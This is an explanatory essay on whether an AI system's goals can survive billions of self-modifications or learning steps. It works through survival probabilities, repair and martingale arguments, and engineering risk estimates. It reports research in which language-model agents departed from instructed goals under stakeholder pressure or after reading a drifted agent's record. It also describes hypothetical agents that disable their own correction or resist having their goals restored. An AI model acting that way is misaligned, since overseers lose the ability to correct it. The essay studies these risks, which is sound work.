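# Long-run stability of AI goals when every step carries a small chance of drift

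## What it means for an AI to keep its goals

Goal stability is the persistence of an AI system's goals over time. A system may start with exactly the goals its designers intended, but those goals could change as it rewrites parts of its own code, learns from experience or runs for many years. The long-run question is whether goals can last through a very large number of such events when each carries a small risk of changing them.

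If each self-modification has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting an AI's goals, a system that modifies itself once a second will make a billion modifications in about 32 years, with a thousand expected failures. Even with less frequent risks, failures add up over longer periods. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. At a risk of one in a million per year, the expected number of failures is one over a million years and a million over a trillion years. An institution could keep its values that long only if the yearly risk were far smaller, if something repaired the failures, or if the failures were not independent of one another.

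### Terms

Forethought counts an AI as having a goal when it systematically picks actions that are good at achieving that goal. For example, a system that runs a city's water supply has safe drinking water as its goal if it reliably chooses the chemical doses, repairs and tests that keep the water safe, even if it sometimes misjudges a dose. This definition is about what the system does and leaves open whether the system has anything like a human wish.

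A step is one occasion on which goals could change, such as a self-modification, a learning update, a long task or a year of operation. If the operators retrain the water system every month and count each retraining as a step, a century contains 1,200 steps. The choice of step matters because a risk of one in a million per retraining is about twelve in a million per year.

Drift is a change in what a system pursues that its original goals would not endorse. The water system drifts if, after some retraining, it starts to treat low costs as an end in themselves and lets the water quality decline. Defection is an act against the goals a system's designers gave it, whether or not the system's goals have changed lastingly. A water system that falsifies one test result because a manager pressures it, but reports honestly from then on, has defected without drifting.

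The per-step risk, which statisticians call the hazard, is the chance that goals fail at a given step if they have held until then. If one in a million of the systems whose goals held through 1,199 retrainings loses them at the next, the per-step risk of the 1,200th retraining is one in a million. The survival probability is the chance that goals have held through all steps so far. A survival probability of 0.9 after a century means that nine in ten such systems would still pursue safe water.

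Independence is the assumption that knowing whether one failure occurred doesn't change an observer's estimate of the chance of another. An engineer who treats retrainings as independent will estimate the same chance of failure for the next one even after seeing a hundred go well.

### Four things that can change

The phrase "the AI's goals" covers four different things: the stored record of a goal, the learned network or memory that carries it, the interpretation of the concepts in it, and the system's behaviour under pressure. Protecting one of these can leave the others unprotected.

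The stored record holds the description of the goal. It may be a written instruction, a formula or, in Forethought's more ambitious version, an entire digital mind that later generations could consult about cases nobody foresaw. With enough redundant copies and error-correcting codes, computers can make random corruption of the record as rare as needed, provided that errors occur independently. A meteor that hits the computer damages every bit at once, so Forethought would also keep copies in distant places.

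A record of a goal doesn't produce behavior by itself, though. In a system built by machine learning, a network of numerical weights, perhaps with notes from past work, turns the goal into choices, and learning alters that network. Forethought points out that error correction guarantees only that data stay intact and programs run correctly. It doesn't prevent changes that result from correct processing. A learning algorithm can run for a year without a hardware fault and still produce a network that pursues a different goal. How likely this is depends on the design. If engineers could keep the goal separate from everything else the system learns, learning new facts need not change it. But human values seem to be mixed in with heuristics and intuitions, and Forethought sees no guarantee that an AI's values would be easier to separate.

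In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues call this kind of change motivation drift. Their simplest example is a person who learns to like mushrooms. They explain drift by association. Things that regularly predict a reward become rewarding themselves, so people come to pursue money, and even stamp collecting, for its own sake. Herd later wrote, in *The alignment stability problem*, that a great advantage of deep networks is that they stop learning once their developers release them. He did not expect this to last, because developers have strong reasons to build agents that keep learning.

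Even if neither the record nor the motivation changes, the concepts in the goal can still shift. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model of the world at all. The agent no longer knows what its goal refers to, even though the wording is unchanged.

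De Blanc proposed a way to translate goals from an old model to a new one and tried it on a very small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program searched for a pair of mappings between the five new squares and the four old ones that would make both models predict nearly the same movements and sensations. In the best of ten runs, the new right-hand end matched the old one and the new middle square divided about evenly between the two old middle squares, so the translated goal was what most people would expect. But the program settled on other solutions from other random starting points, so an agent that relied on such a search might reinterpret its goal differently depending on where the search began. De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it takes too much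 computation for large models.

Changes in the world can have the same effect as changes in physics. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) gives the example of a system whose developers train it to value transparency, meaning clear explanations of its reasoning. The system later becomes able to produce explanations that are clear and convincing but don't reflect how it reached its answer. Transparency could now mean either clear explanation or faithful explanation, and the original training doesn't determine which one the system should value. Consent becomes ambiguous in a similar way once users approve actions out of trust that the system has cultivated. Spizzirri holds that retraining on new data will not help, because people still express their preferences in the old vocabulary. That seems too strong, since people who notice that a word has become ambiguous can coin new words and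 ask about each. One could also reply that the developers wanted faithful explanations all along and failed to say so. Either way, a system that keeps its original instruction cannot tell from that instruction alone which meaning to follow.

Herd and colleagues call the shift in concepts representation drift, and they find that hard-wiring the goal, the obvious remedy for motivation drift, makes representation drift worse. New likings can no longer replace the goal, but everything then depends on how the agent interprets it. An agent told to make people happy might start with conventional methods and conclude, as it learns more, that forcibly giving people heroin serves the goal better. People have some protection against this because their values do not all depend on one definition. A Christian who loses his faith, for example, often goes on helping the poor because the habit has acquired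 a value of its own. But this protection comes from the same associative learning that lets people pick up new and unwanted goals, so a designer may be unable to reduce both risks at once.

A model's behaviour can change under pressure even when the record of its goal stays in view and its network does not change. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in a *Technical Report* on goal drift, put language models (AIs trained to produce text) in charge of a simulated investment fund, with software tools to buy and sell shares. The standing instructions told the model, for instance, to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Emails from stakeholders and news of successful competitors then nudged it towards profit, without instructing it to change its goal. The researchers scored the shortfall against an undisturbed run, so a model that put 80% of its budget into low-emission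 shares when left alone and 60% under pressure would score 0.2. All the models they tested departed from the goal to some degree. The models received no further training during these runs; only the text in front of them changed. Arike and colleagues call the result goal drift, but they state that they make no claims about internal states. In the terms used here, their score shows that the models defected but not whether they drifted.

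A perfect copy of the record is still useful because later systems can compare themselves with it. Forethought also suggests starting up an unchanged copy of the original mind to judge each hard case, since that copy will have had no earlier chance to drift. But the copy must first learn about the case, and if the world has changed a great deal, it will have a lot to learn. That learning brings back the risk of drift that the fresh copy was meant to avoid. For ordinary work, constant resets would also leave the systems too ignorant to act competently.

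### Drift, endorsed change and mistakes

Some departures from earlier conduct are errors rather than changes of goal, as when a faulty sensor leads the water system to add too much chlorine. Forethought separates the two by asking whether the action was an accident or was optimised to defeat the goal. The distinction matters in practice because a system with a different goal has reason to act against the institution repeatedly, whereas accidents are unlikely to form such a pattern. The system's response to repair is also evidence, since a system that still has its old goal will normally welcome a new sensor.

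Endorsed change is harder to distinguish from drift. A water system that stops using lead pipes after learning about lead poisoning behaves very differently, but its original goal fully supports the change. Forethought offers three signs that an AI exposed to new information has drifted instead. Its new wishes may flatly contradict values the original version stated unambiguously. A less-informed version of the AI, given a short and faithful summary of those wishes, may be confident that they break a rule it never wanted broken. Or the AI's conclusions may depend on something it would itself consider irrelevant, such as the order in which it encountered the arguments.

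Engineers can test for these signs, but each can mislead. A less-informed judge may reject a sound conclusion because the judge lacks the evidence for it. Varying the order of arguments exposes arbitrary conclusions, but the test will miss an error if every copy makes the same one whatever the order. To be safe, an institution could keep its systems away from troubling ideas altogether, but Forethought acknowledges that such measures can prevent changes that reflection would justify as well as those it would not.

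*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that nobody can guard against bad value drift without a stance on which values are better. It suggests that a new value can count as an improvement when it corrects an error or omission in the old one. This criterion helps with the lead pipes example, but it helps less when the old and new values disagree about what was an error, because each set is then right by its own standards.

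Measurements of drift mostly don't address what it means for an AI to keep its goals. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), a study of simulated personas that converse with one another, compares each persona's position on a value in its first two conversations with its position over the whole history, and counts any difference as drift. This method doesn't distinguish a persona that changed its mind for a good reason from one that gave way to repetition. On the stricter of two scoring schemes, 1.9% of personas drifted with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B, the least stable model. Despite these low individual rates, the conversations still distorted the mix of values that the researchers had intended for the population.

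Learned systems pose a deeper problem because their starting goal may itself be indefinite. Engineers can compare two versions of a formula line by line, but no line of a network's code states its goal. They have to infer the goal from the network's behavior, and the same behavior fits many goals. Spizzirri makes this point about people, whose recorded choices look identical whether they come from a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding. Suppose the water system has always kept the water both safe and cheap because the two never conflicted. In its thirtieth year they conflict, and it chooses low cost over safety. Its goal may have drifted, or it may have pursued low cost from the first day and nobody had occasion to find out. The thirty-year record fits both explanations, but only drift would be a failure of stability.

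### Independence across steps and across copies

The thousand failures in the opening example are an average, and averages add up the same way whether or not the failures are independent. Independence affects how the failures are spread across systems. If each of a billion steps carries a separate one-in-a-million risk, almost every system suffers close to a thousand failures, and the chance of none at all is about one in 10 to the power of 434. Suppose instead that one system in a million has a hidden flaw that ruins its goals at every step, while the others never fail. The average across all systems is still a thousand failures per billion steps, but 999,999 systems in a million keep their goals to the end. The definition of per-step risk reflects this difference, because after one successful step the risk in the second case falls from one in a million to zero.

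A majority vote among copies of a system running at the same time protects against defection mainly when the copies defect independently. If a thousand copies vote on each decision and each defects independently on one decision in a hundred, about ten defect on a typical decision and the other 990 outvote them. But if the defections have a shared cause, such as a misleading document that every copy reads, all thousand may defect together on one decision in a hundred, and the vote doesn't help. Forethought therefore recommends voting as a protection against drift that is effectively random, and recommends giving the voters slightly different backgrounds.

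If the average risk is held fixed, a system is more likely to get through its whole history without drifting when the risk at different steps has a shared cause. When copies of a system share a cause of failure, they tend to fail together, so a vote among them can't reliably catch the failures. But if a single rogue copy could cause irreparable damage, a thousand independent copies are more dangerous than a thousand that fail together, because on almost every decision at least one of the independent copies will defect.

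Failures can also spread. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent language-model agents in a stock-trading simulation held to their goal well under direct pressure, but often drifted when shown the record of a weaker agent that had drifted. In the same way, an agent could carry a failure from one step to the next by reading its own old notes, and copies of an agent could spread it by reading one another's notes.

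Evidence about whether an AI's failures are independent over time is a poor guide to whether they are independent across copies, and vice versa. An engineer who watches a single system hold its goals through a million steps learns that it probably has no flaw that acts often, but learns almost nothing about whether its copies would fail together. Running a thousand copies on the same input for a day shows how often they fail together on that input, but not what any of them will do after a million further learning updates.

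## How small risks add up over many steps

An engineer who knows the per-step risk can calculate the survival probability. Take a step to be one self-modification, and suppose that each carries the same risk p of corrupting the goals. The goals then hold through the first step with probability 1 - p. To hold through two steps they must hold at the first and, having held, hold again at the second, which has probability (1 - p) × (1 - p). After n steps the survival probability is

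(1 - p)^n

With a risk of 1% and 100 steps, this is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 36.6%.

A simpler formula is almost as accurate when p is small. The natural logarithm of 1 - p is then very close to -p, so the logarithm of the survival probability is close to -pn, and

(1 - p)^n ≈ e^(-pn)

where e is about 2.718. For 100 steps at 1%, the approximation gives 36.8%. Only the product pn matters, which is the expected number of failures. A million steps at one in a million are therefore as dangerous as a billion steps at one in a billion.

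For a billion steps, the formula gives these results:

| Risk per step | Expected failures | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 1,000 | about 1 in 10^434 |
| 10^-8 | 10 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 10^-9 | 1 | 37% |
| 10^-10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10^-11 | 0.01 | 99% |

Over a billion steps, cutting the risk per step from 10^-8 to 10^-10 changes failure from nearly certain to unlikely. A designer who wants a 99% chance of survival needs pn, the risk per step times the number of steps, to be about 0.01, which means a risk of about 10^-11 per step. At that risk, the chance of survival falls to 90% after ten billion steps and to about 1 in 22,000 after a trillion. If the risk per step is constant and above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

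These figures are more alarming the faster the steps follow one another. If the water system is retrained monthly, it will take 83 million years to reach a billion retrainings. At a risk of one in a million each time, it has a 99.9% chance of getting through its first century without drifting. Software that rewrites itself could reach a billion steps much sooner. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated that processors running at two billion cycles a second can perform about 10^15 consecutive operations in a week. A system that modified itself a billion times in that week would have about a million operations for each change.

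### The billion-modification argument

Yudkowsky used this arithmetic to argue that ordinary care cannot keep a self-modifying AI's goals safe. In 2008 he called for guarantees that would hold through a billion modifications in a row, and he later explained why in discussions on LessWrong, an online forum he founded, and elsewhere. Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* quotes his bluntest explanation, in which he wrote that an AI that doesn't prove its changes correct has "a conditionally independent failure probability each time" and so is guaranteed to go wrong over a billion modifications. He gave an AI that does prove them correct some chance of working, provided its designers get everything else right.

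Calling failure over a billion modifications "guaranteed" is accurate only if the risk per modification is well above one in a billion. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) did not expect testing to bring the risk low enough. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, judges a change by its average performance on a set of test problems, and he considered such methods unsuitable for changes that could fail catastrophically, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the goals. Suppose a procedure for approving changes lets through a goal-corrupting one once in every hundred million. By the survival formula, an engineer who watches it approve a million changes has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, yet the procedure has only about 1 chance in 22,000 of approving a billion without one. Yudkowsky turned to mathematical proof because a proof is as reliable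 as its axioms, so a long series of proofs from true axioms adds no significant new risk at each step.

Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician who worked on the same research programme, defended this view with a thought experiment. A copy of a human mind, running on a computer, tries to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small edits to itself while keeping its values. It checks each edit with careful but imperfect human reasoning. Fallenstein expected that the copy would either lose its values or work out how much confidence each edit required and give up long before the billionth.

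Giving up early may be a reasonable choice, though. A system that made only a thousand large, well-studied modifications could tolerate a risk of one in 100,000 at each and still have a 99% chance of keeping its goals. But it might not be free to improve in fewer, bigger jumps. Tomasik notes that AIs that compete with one another may face pressure to improve quickly even if their goals become less secure. Work on the underlying design problem continues. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) describes it as building systems that can upgrade themselves in unforeseen ways and still preserve certain critical properties.

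### A floor under the risk

The phrase "conditionally independent" suggests that the argument works only if failures at different steps are independent. In fact a weaker assumption is enough. Write h(k) for the per-step risk at step k. The survival probability after n steps is always

(1 - h(1)) × (1 - h(2)) × ... × (1 - h(n))

whether or not the failures are related, because each factor already takes the earlier successes into account. If every h(k) is at least some fixed number c above zero, the product is at most (1 - c)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Eventual failure is then certain, however the risks at different steps depend on one another.

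For example, the water system's risk of drift might be one in a thousand after a difficult retraining and one in a million after an easy one, and difficult retrainings might tend to follow one another. The failures would then not be independent, but the risk would never fall below one in a million, so the chance that the goals have survived would still drop to a half or lower within about 693,000 retrainings.

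Even if the risk of drift at each step is independent of the others, failure is not certain, because the risk can shrink from one step to the next. If it shrinks fast enough, drift may never happen. The dispute is therefore about whether the risk per step has a floor, a level it never falls below, and how high that floor is. A floor of 10^-10 would probably leave the goals intact over a billion steps but would almost certainly ruin them over a trillion. If the only danger is a hidden flaw that a system either has or lacks, there may be no floor.

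### Finding and repairing drift

The survival formula treats the first failure as final. A critic on LessWrong objected that this ignores repair. Even if the original designers don't solve goal drift, the fourth or tenth generation of the design might, and nobody should assume that a bug will go unnoticed through a billion modifications. The critic argued that compounding small risks doesn't establish near-certain failure, but didn't claim that success was inevitable.

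In one model of how much repair can help, a system's goals are sound, drifted or permanently lost. At each step, sound goals have a 0.001 chance of drifting, and drifted goals have a 0.1 chance of being repaired and a 0.001 chance of becoming permanently lost, perhaps because the system disables whatever could correct it. Otherwise, the goals stay as they are.

On average, sound goals drift after 1,000 steps. The drift lasts about ten steps, and 100 times out of 101 it is repaired; otherwise it becomes permanent. Permanent failure therefore takes an average of 101 cycles, each with about 1,000 sound steps and ten drifted ones, or about 102,000 steps in total. Without repair, it would take only 2,000 steps on average, about a fiftieth as long. Before permanent failure, the goals are sound about 99% of the time. But only about one system in 18,000 would avoid permanent failure for a million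 steps, and practically none would avoid it for a billion.

Faster repair has limited benefit. Even if engineers corrected nearly every drift at the next step, the system would still fail permanently after only about a million steps on average, because each new drift would carry a small chance of irreversible loss. If no drift were ever permanent, the system would still drift about once in every thousand steps, but at any moment in the far future there would be a 99% chance that its goals were sound. The critic's reply therefore holds if every drift can be repaired, or if the risk of permanent loss keeps shrinking.

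Drift may become permanent. Tomasik cites Steve Omohundro's example of an agent that loves books, whose goals an arsonist changes so that it enjoys burning them. Omohundro argued that such an agent would go to great lengths to prevent the change, since its future self would destroy what it now values. By the same logic, the altered agent would resist anyone who tried to restore its love of books. Tomasik also suggests that goal preservation may be a stable state, like a hole that a golf ball eventually falls into after rolling about at random. He allows that the ball might never find the hole, or that something might easily knock it out again. If the comparison holds, an agent could settle into preserving goals other than its original ones.

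A flaw might also corrupt the process that looks for flaws. Another commenter replied to the critic that a bug in the code that decides on self-modifications could make an AI mislabel its bugs or add new ones. If one drift in a hundred in the three-condition model disables repair in this way, permanent failure takes about 51,000 steps on average instead of 102,000. Even perfect repair of all the other drifts could not raise this average much above 100,000, because a drift that disables repair occurs about once every 100,000 steps. A checker that shares no code or training with the system it checks would be less vulnerable, provided the system could not alter it.

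Even a working checker needs a record of what to restore. Errors that make a program less competent tend to be noticeable, because the program does worse at whatever it is trying to do. An error that replaces one goal with another need not make the program less competent at anything, so its performance would give it no reason to change back. The AI could still learn what its designers had intended, but it could know this without having any motive to act on it. The critic is right that an intelligent agent does not act at random, but an agent whose goal has changed will use its intelligence to pursue the new goal. Repair requires a person or process that still follows the original goals and has the power to act on them.

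The same requirement applies when goals shift gradually. Suppose each step moves a goal by one unit, up or down at random. The movements partly cancel, but after a billion steps the goal will typically be about 32,000 units from where it began. If each step also undoes 1% of the accumulated distance from the original, the typical distance settles at about seven units, however long the system runs. A persistent bias is worse. If every step moved the goal one unit in the same direction, it would end up about 100 units away even with this correction. The correction also works only if it refers to the original. If each version were instead copied from its immediate predecessor, with a random error of one unit, the errors would accumulate as before.

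### Risks that fall fast enough

In another reply to Yudkowsky, the writer accepted that failures might be permanent but questioned whether the risk would stay constant. If the chances of critical failure at successive stages were 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, they would sum to about 0.011. The chance of ever failing can't exceed that sum, so such a system would survive forever with a probability of about 98.9%.

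If no single step is certain to fail, the chance of surviving forever is above zero when the per-step risks have a finite sum and zero when the sum is infinite. The chance of surviving a step with risk h is 1 - h, which is never greater than e^(-h). The chance of surviving all the steps so far is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of their risks, and it goes to zero if that sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the risks from some step onwards add up to less than one, so a system that reaches that step has some chance of never failing afterwards. It also has some chance of reaching that step, because only finitely many steps come before it and none of them is certain to fail.

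Drift can be certain in the long run even if the risk at each step shrinks towards zero, because the risks can still have an infinite sum. Suppose the risks at successive steps are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The probability of surviving n steps without drift is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which cancels to 1/(n + 1). After a billion steps, it is about one in a billion. There is a lasting chance of survival if the risks fall as 1/n^2 rather than 1/n. With risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability of survival never falls below a half.

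Even when goals are certain to drift eventually, it can take a very long time. If the risk of drift starts at 1% and falls as 1/n, so that it is 0.1% at the tenth step and 0.01% at the hundredth, the goals still have about an 81% chance of surviving a billion steps, and their chance of survival doesn't fall to 50% until around 10^30 steps. If the risk starts at 1% but falls as 1/n^2, the chance of survival levels off at about 98%. For an institution that wants its goals to last a billion steps, the starting risk and its early decline matter more than whether the risks over infinitely many steps have a finite sum.

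One participant in the LessWrong discussion asked how risks could decline if they were statistically independent. Independent events can have any probabilities, so a decline is mathematically possible, but something has to cause it. The participant granted that humanity or weaker AIs might solve many problems between self-modifications, but thought it implausible that there would be enough help or enough time. The person who proposed the falling series expected stability to improve by default, and compared AI with the Chinese economy, which stagnated for a long time and then grew more and more reliably. The comparison is weak evidence about goals, because an economy can get better at growing while the purposes its growth serves change completely.

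A more capable AI might also make each modification safer. But it might stop reducing the risk once it reached 10^-10 per step, because further checking would use up resources. The competitive pressure that Tomasik describes would make this more likely.

Another drawback of falling risks is that they protect whatever goals the system has once the risk has become small. In the series that starts at 0.01, nine-tenths of the total risk comes from the first step. The scenario that Yudkowsky regarded as the default in *What I Think, If Not Why* follows the same pattern. Researchers with shallow insight build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and some of the changes cause its values to drift. The AI then becomes clever enough to guarantee its later improvements, and its values freeze for ever. Its per-step risk has fallen to zero, but the goals it keeps are no longer the ones its designers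 gave it.

### Balancing risks with a martingale

Jacob Steinhardt, then a machine learning graduate student, proposed looking for a martingale as a way to limit the total risk without mathematical proof of each change. A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game. He described it as a process whose failures are correlated with one another, because an equally weighted chance of moving away from failure offsets any chance of moving towards it. Such a process can be random at every step and still have a limited chance of ever failing.

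Fallenstein worked out how this might apply. Imagine the leader of an intergalactic civilisation who controls a fraction X of the universe's resources. X lies between 0 and 1, and if it ever reaches 0 it stays there. The leader finds a strategy under which X never falls in expectation, so that at any later time the expected value of X is at least its present value. (Steinhardt pointed out that the technical name for this is a submartingale, since the expected value may also rise.) Because X is never more than 1, its expected value can't exceed the chance that it is above 0. Therefore

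chance that X is above 0 later ≥ expected later value of X ≥ present value of X

Once X, the leader's share of resources, reaches 0, it stays there, so if X is above 0 at a given time, it has never been 0 before then. A leader who starts with 90% of the resources therefore has at least a 90% chance of always keeping some of them. For an AI, X would be a score for the system's quality, with 0 representing catastrophe.

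A risk can recur over many steps without making failure certain. Suppose a system's score starts at 0.9 and moves up or down by 0.1 with equal probability until it reaches 0, where the system fails, or 1, where it is permanently safe. The score reaches 1 nine times out of ten. Most systems that last a long time do so because they have already reached 1.

This result doesn't contradict the argument from a floor, because the two sets of assumptions can't both hold forever. Suppose a system with a score of 0.9 faces a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe at every step. To keep the expected score from falling, the score has to rise slightly each time the system survives. After about 105,000 steps it would reach its maximum of 1, but the risk of catastrophe would continue, so the expected score would then have to fall. A designer who wants the martingale guarantee to last must therefore make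 the per-step risk of catastrophe shrink fast enough that its sum over all steps is finite.

Fallenstein made a related objection, that the proposal mostly restates the problem. Designers already wanted a positive chance of never failing, and the martingale condition doesn't give them a way to achieve it. Steinhardt accepted that it might be only a rephrasing but thought a good rephrasing could lead to designs. For instance, a system might take a risk only when it expected to gain information that would reduce its future risks by at least as much. The water system would then accept a risky retraining if the operators expected to learn enough to make later retrainings correspondingly safer. Unlike the demand for survival alone, this gives designers a rule for choosing among actions, but they would still need reliable estimates of both the risk and the value of the information.

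Yudkowsky's doubts about testing apply to those estimates. A test on past cases supports a statistical guarantee about future cases if both come from the same distribution, but a change of context can make the distributions differ. If the water system's operators measured its quality only when safety and low cost didn't conflict, they could infer little from the score about its quality in the first year when the two did. One participant in the discussion pointed out that not all statistical tests require independent cases from a single distribution. Still, any test needs some assumption connecting tested cases to untested ones, and a self-modifying system is likely to encounter situations that its testers never imagined.

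Small errors in the estimates would also add up. Suppose the designers believe that the expected score never falls, but it actually falls by a billionth at each step. A system that starts at 0.9 then has a guarantee of only 0.8 after a hundred million steps, and none after 900 million. To rely on the martingale for a billion steps, the designers would have to know the expected change in the score to within far less than a billionth per step. That is about as hard to establish by testing as the tiny failure risks that the method was meant to replace.

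## When the steps share an unknown flaw

A probability can describe chance in the world or ignorance about a fixed fact. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and studying the coin won't change that. Suppose a trick coin has either two heads or two tails. Someone who doesn't know which will also give heads a 50% chance, but a single toss reveals how every later toss will land. For that person, the chance of ten heads in a row is 50% with the trick coin, compared with about one in a thousand with the fair coin.

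Engineers call uncertainty from chance aleatory and uncertainty from ignorance epistemic. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, class uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory otherwise. The two often occur together. Li, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, gives the example of wind on a building, which varies at random, though engineers have to use historical data to estimate how it varies. The division is contested in machine learning, where *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two categories cannot express all the quantities researchers care about. The important question for goal drift is whether a successful step should make engineers more confident about the next one.

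### A flaw that a design has or lacks

Yudkowsky's billion-modification argument treats failures at successive self-modifications as independent, like tosses of a fair coin. A commenter on LessWrong objected that they cannot be independent, because the design either has a flaw that spoils some of its modifications or doesn't. Four failures in the first seven modifications would mean the flaw certainly exists, while success in the first ten would make a serious flaw less likely but wouldn't rule out one that rarely causes failures.

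For example, suppose engineers believe there is a 50% chance that a design has a flaw. A flawed design has a 1% chance of losing its goals at each self-modification, and a sound design never loses them. The average risk at the first step is 0.5%. If the engineers treat this as an independent risk at each of 1,000 steps, they get a survival probability of

0.995^1000 ≈ 0.7%

But neither design has a risk of 0.5%. The correct method is to work out the survival probability of each design and then take the average:

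0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.99^1000 ≈ 50%

A flawed design has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 steps, so nearly all of the 50% survival probability comes from the possibility that the design is sound. The survival probability therefore stays at about 50% even over a million or a billion steps.

The engineers' estimate of the per-step risk falls with each successful step. After 100 steps, they should put the chance of a flaw at 27% and the risk at the next step at 0.27%. After 1,000, the chance of a flaw is about 1 in 23,000. The estimated risk keeps falling toward zero, so failure is not certain in the long run. The estimate falls because the engineers learn which design they probably have, not because the system becomes safer.

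The objection shows that multiplying the average risk is a mistake, but Yudkowsky can reply that he wrote of "conditionally independent" failures. If the design is flawed, its failures in this example are independent and will almost certainly ruin the AI's goals. The chance that the goals survive then depends on the chance that the design was sound from the start, which mathematical proof is meant to raise.

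Safety engineers reason about software in the same way. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out that a program's probability of having no dangerous faults is a lower limit on its chance of running safely for any length of time. They imagine a system that must respond correctly to 10,000 independent demands over its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will, engineers could show either that it fails on average at most once in 100,000 demands or that it has a 90% probability of having no faults. Showing the latter would also make them 90% sure over ten million demands.

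Strigini and Povyakalo would not rely on this probability alone. They would also want evidence that any remaining fault would rarely cause a failure. Few people would accept aircraft software that had a 90% chance of being perfect and a 10% chance of containing a fault that caused a catastrophe on 1% of flights.

An advanced AI probably could not have a high chance of being free of flaws. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, limits its method to systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning they might never fail in a specific operating environment. A large neural network is far from simple, and a self-modifying AI may not stay in one environment. If the chance of a flawless design were one in a million instead of 50%, the shared-flaw calculation would offer little reassurance.

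### A risk of unknown size

In practice, engineers may not know how often a flaw would cause failure. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a probability p with a beta distribution, which gives each value of p between 0 and 1 a weight proportional to

p^(a - 1) × (1 - p)^(b - 1)

The numbers *a* and *b* set the distribution's shape, and the average value of *p* is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, interpret the distribution as equivalent to having seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* trials.

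Let p be the unknown risk at each self-modification, the same at every step, and let a = 1. A system with risk p survives n steps with probability (1 - p)^n. Averaging this over all the possible values of p gives

∫ (1 - p)^n × b(1 - p)^(b - 1) dp = b/(b + n)

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. With b = 999, the average risk at the first step is one in 1,000. The table compares this shared, unknown risk with a known risk of one in 1,000 that applies independently at each step.

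| Steps | Survival with a shared, unknown risk | Survival with a known, independent risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 0.005% |
| 100,000 | 1% | about 1 in 10^43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | about e^(-1000), or 1 in 10^434 |

When the risk is unknown, the chance of survival declines slowly because a few systems may have had a very low risk all along. Before the first step, the engineers thought there was about a 0.1% chance that the risk was below one in a million, which matches the chance of surviving a million steps. After n successful steps, the risk at the next one is 1/(b + n + 1). That risk falls too slowly to prevent eventual failure, since the beta distribution gives no weight to a risk of exactly zero. If the engineers believed there was a 50% chance of no flaw, the survival probability would level off at 50%.

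The average risk alone is a poor guide to long-run survival. With a = 0.1 and b = 99.9, the average is still one in 1,000, but more of the weight lies close to zero, and the chance of surviving a million steps is about 40%. With a = 10 and b = 9,990, the average is the same, but the chance of survival is about 1 in 10^20. An expert's estimate of the risk for the first step therefore isn't enough to determine the chance of long-run survival. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic AI risk and that experts often rely on their best guesses. He recommends that policymakers also use methods that don't require a probability.

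### Falling risk without improvement

A group's failure rate can fall even if no member becomes more reliable. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) describes the simplest case, a mixture of two kinds of member, each with its own constant failure rate. Members with the higher rate tend to fail first, so the failure rate among the rest declines.

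This makes it hard to tell how an AI agent's risk of failure changes during a long task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) analysed data from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The step here is a minute of the time a human would need for the task. Ord found that a constant risk per minute explained the data about as well as METR's own curve. With a constant risk, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. He warned in a footnote that some tasks may be riskier per minute than others, which would make the overall risk appear to decline with length even if it were constant within each task. By February 2026 he had concluded that the risk does decline as a task goes on.

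Ruiqi Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the success curves cannot support this conclusion, because a mixture of tasks with different constant risks can produce the same curves. Repeated attempts at the same task provide better evidence. If the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and the risk within each task is constant, an agent should be as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task as in a single attempt at a two-hour task. With the same mix, the risk rises during a task if double successes are more common than that, and falls if they are rarer.

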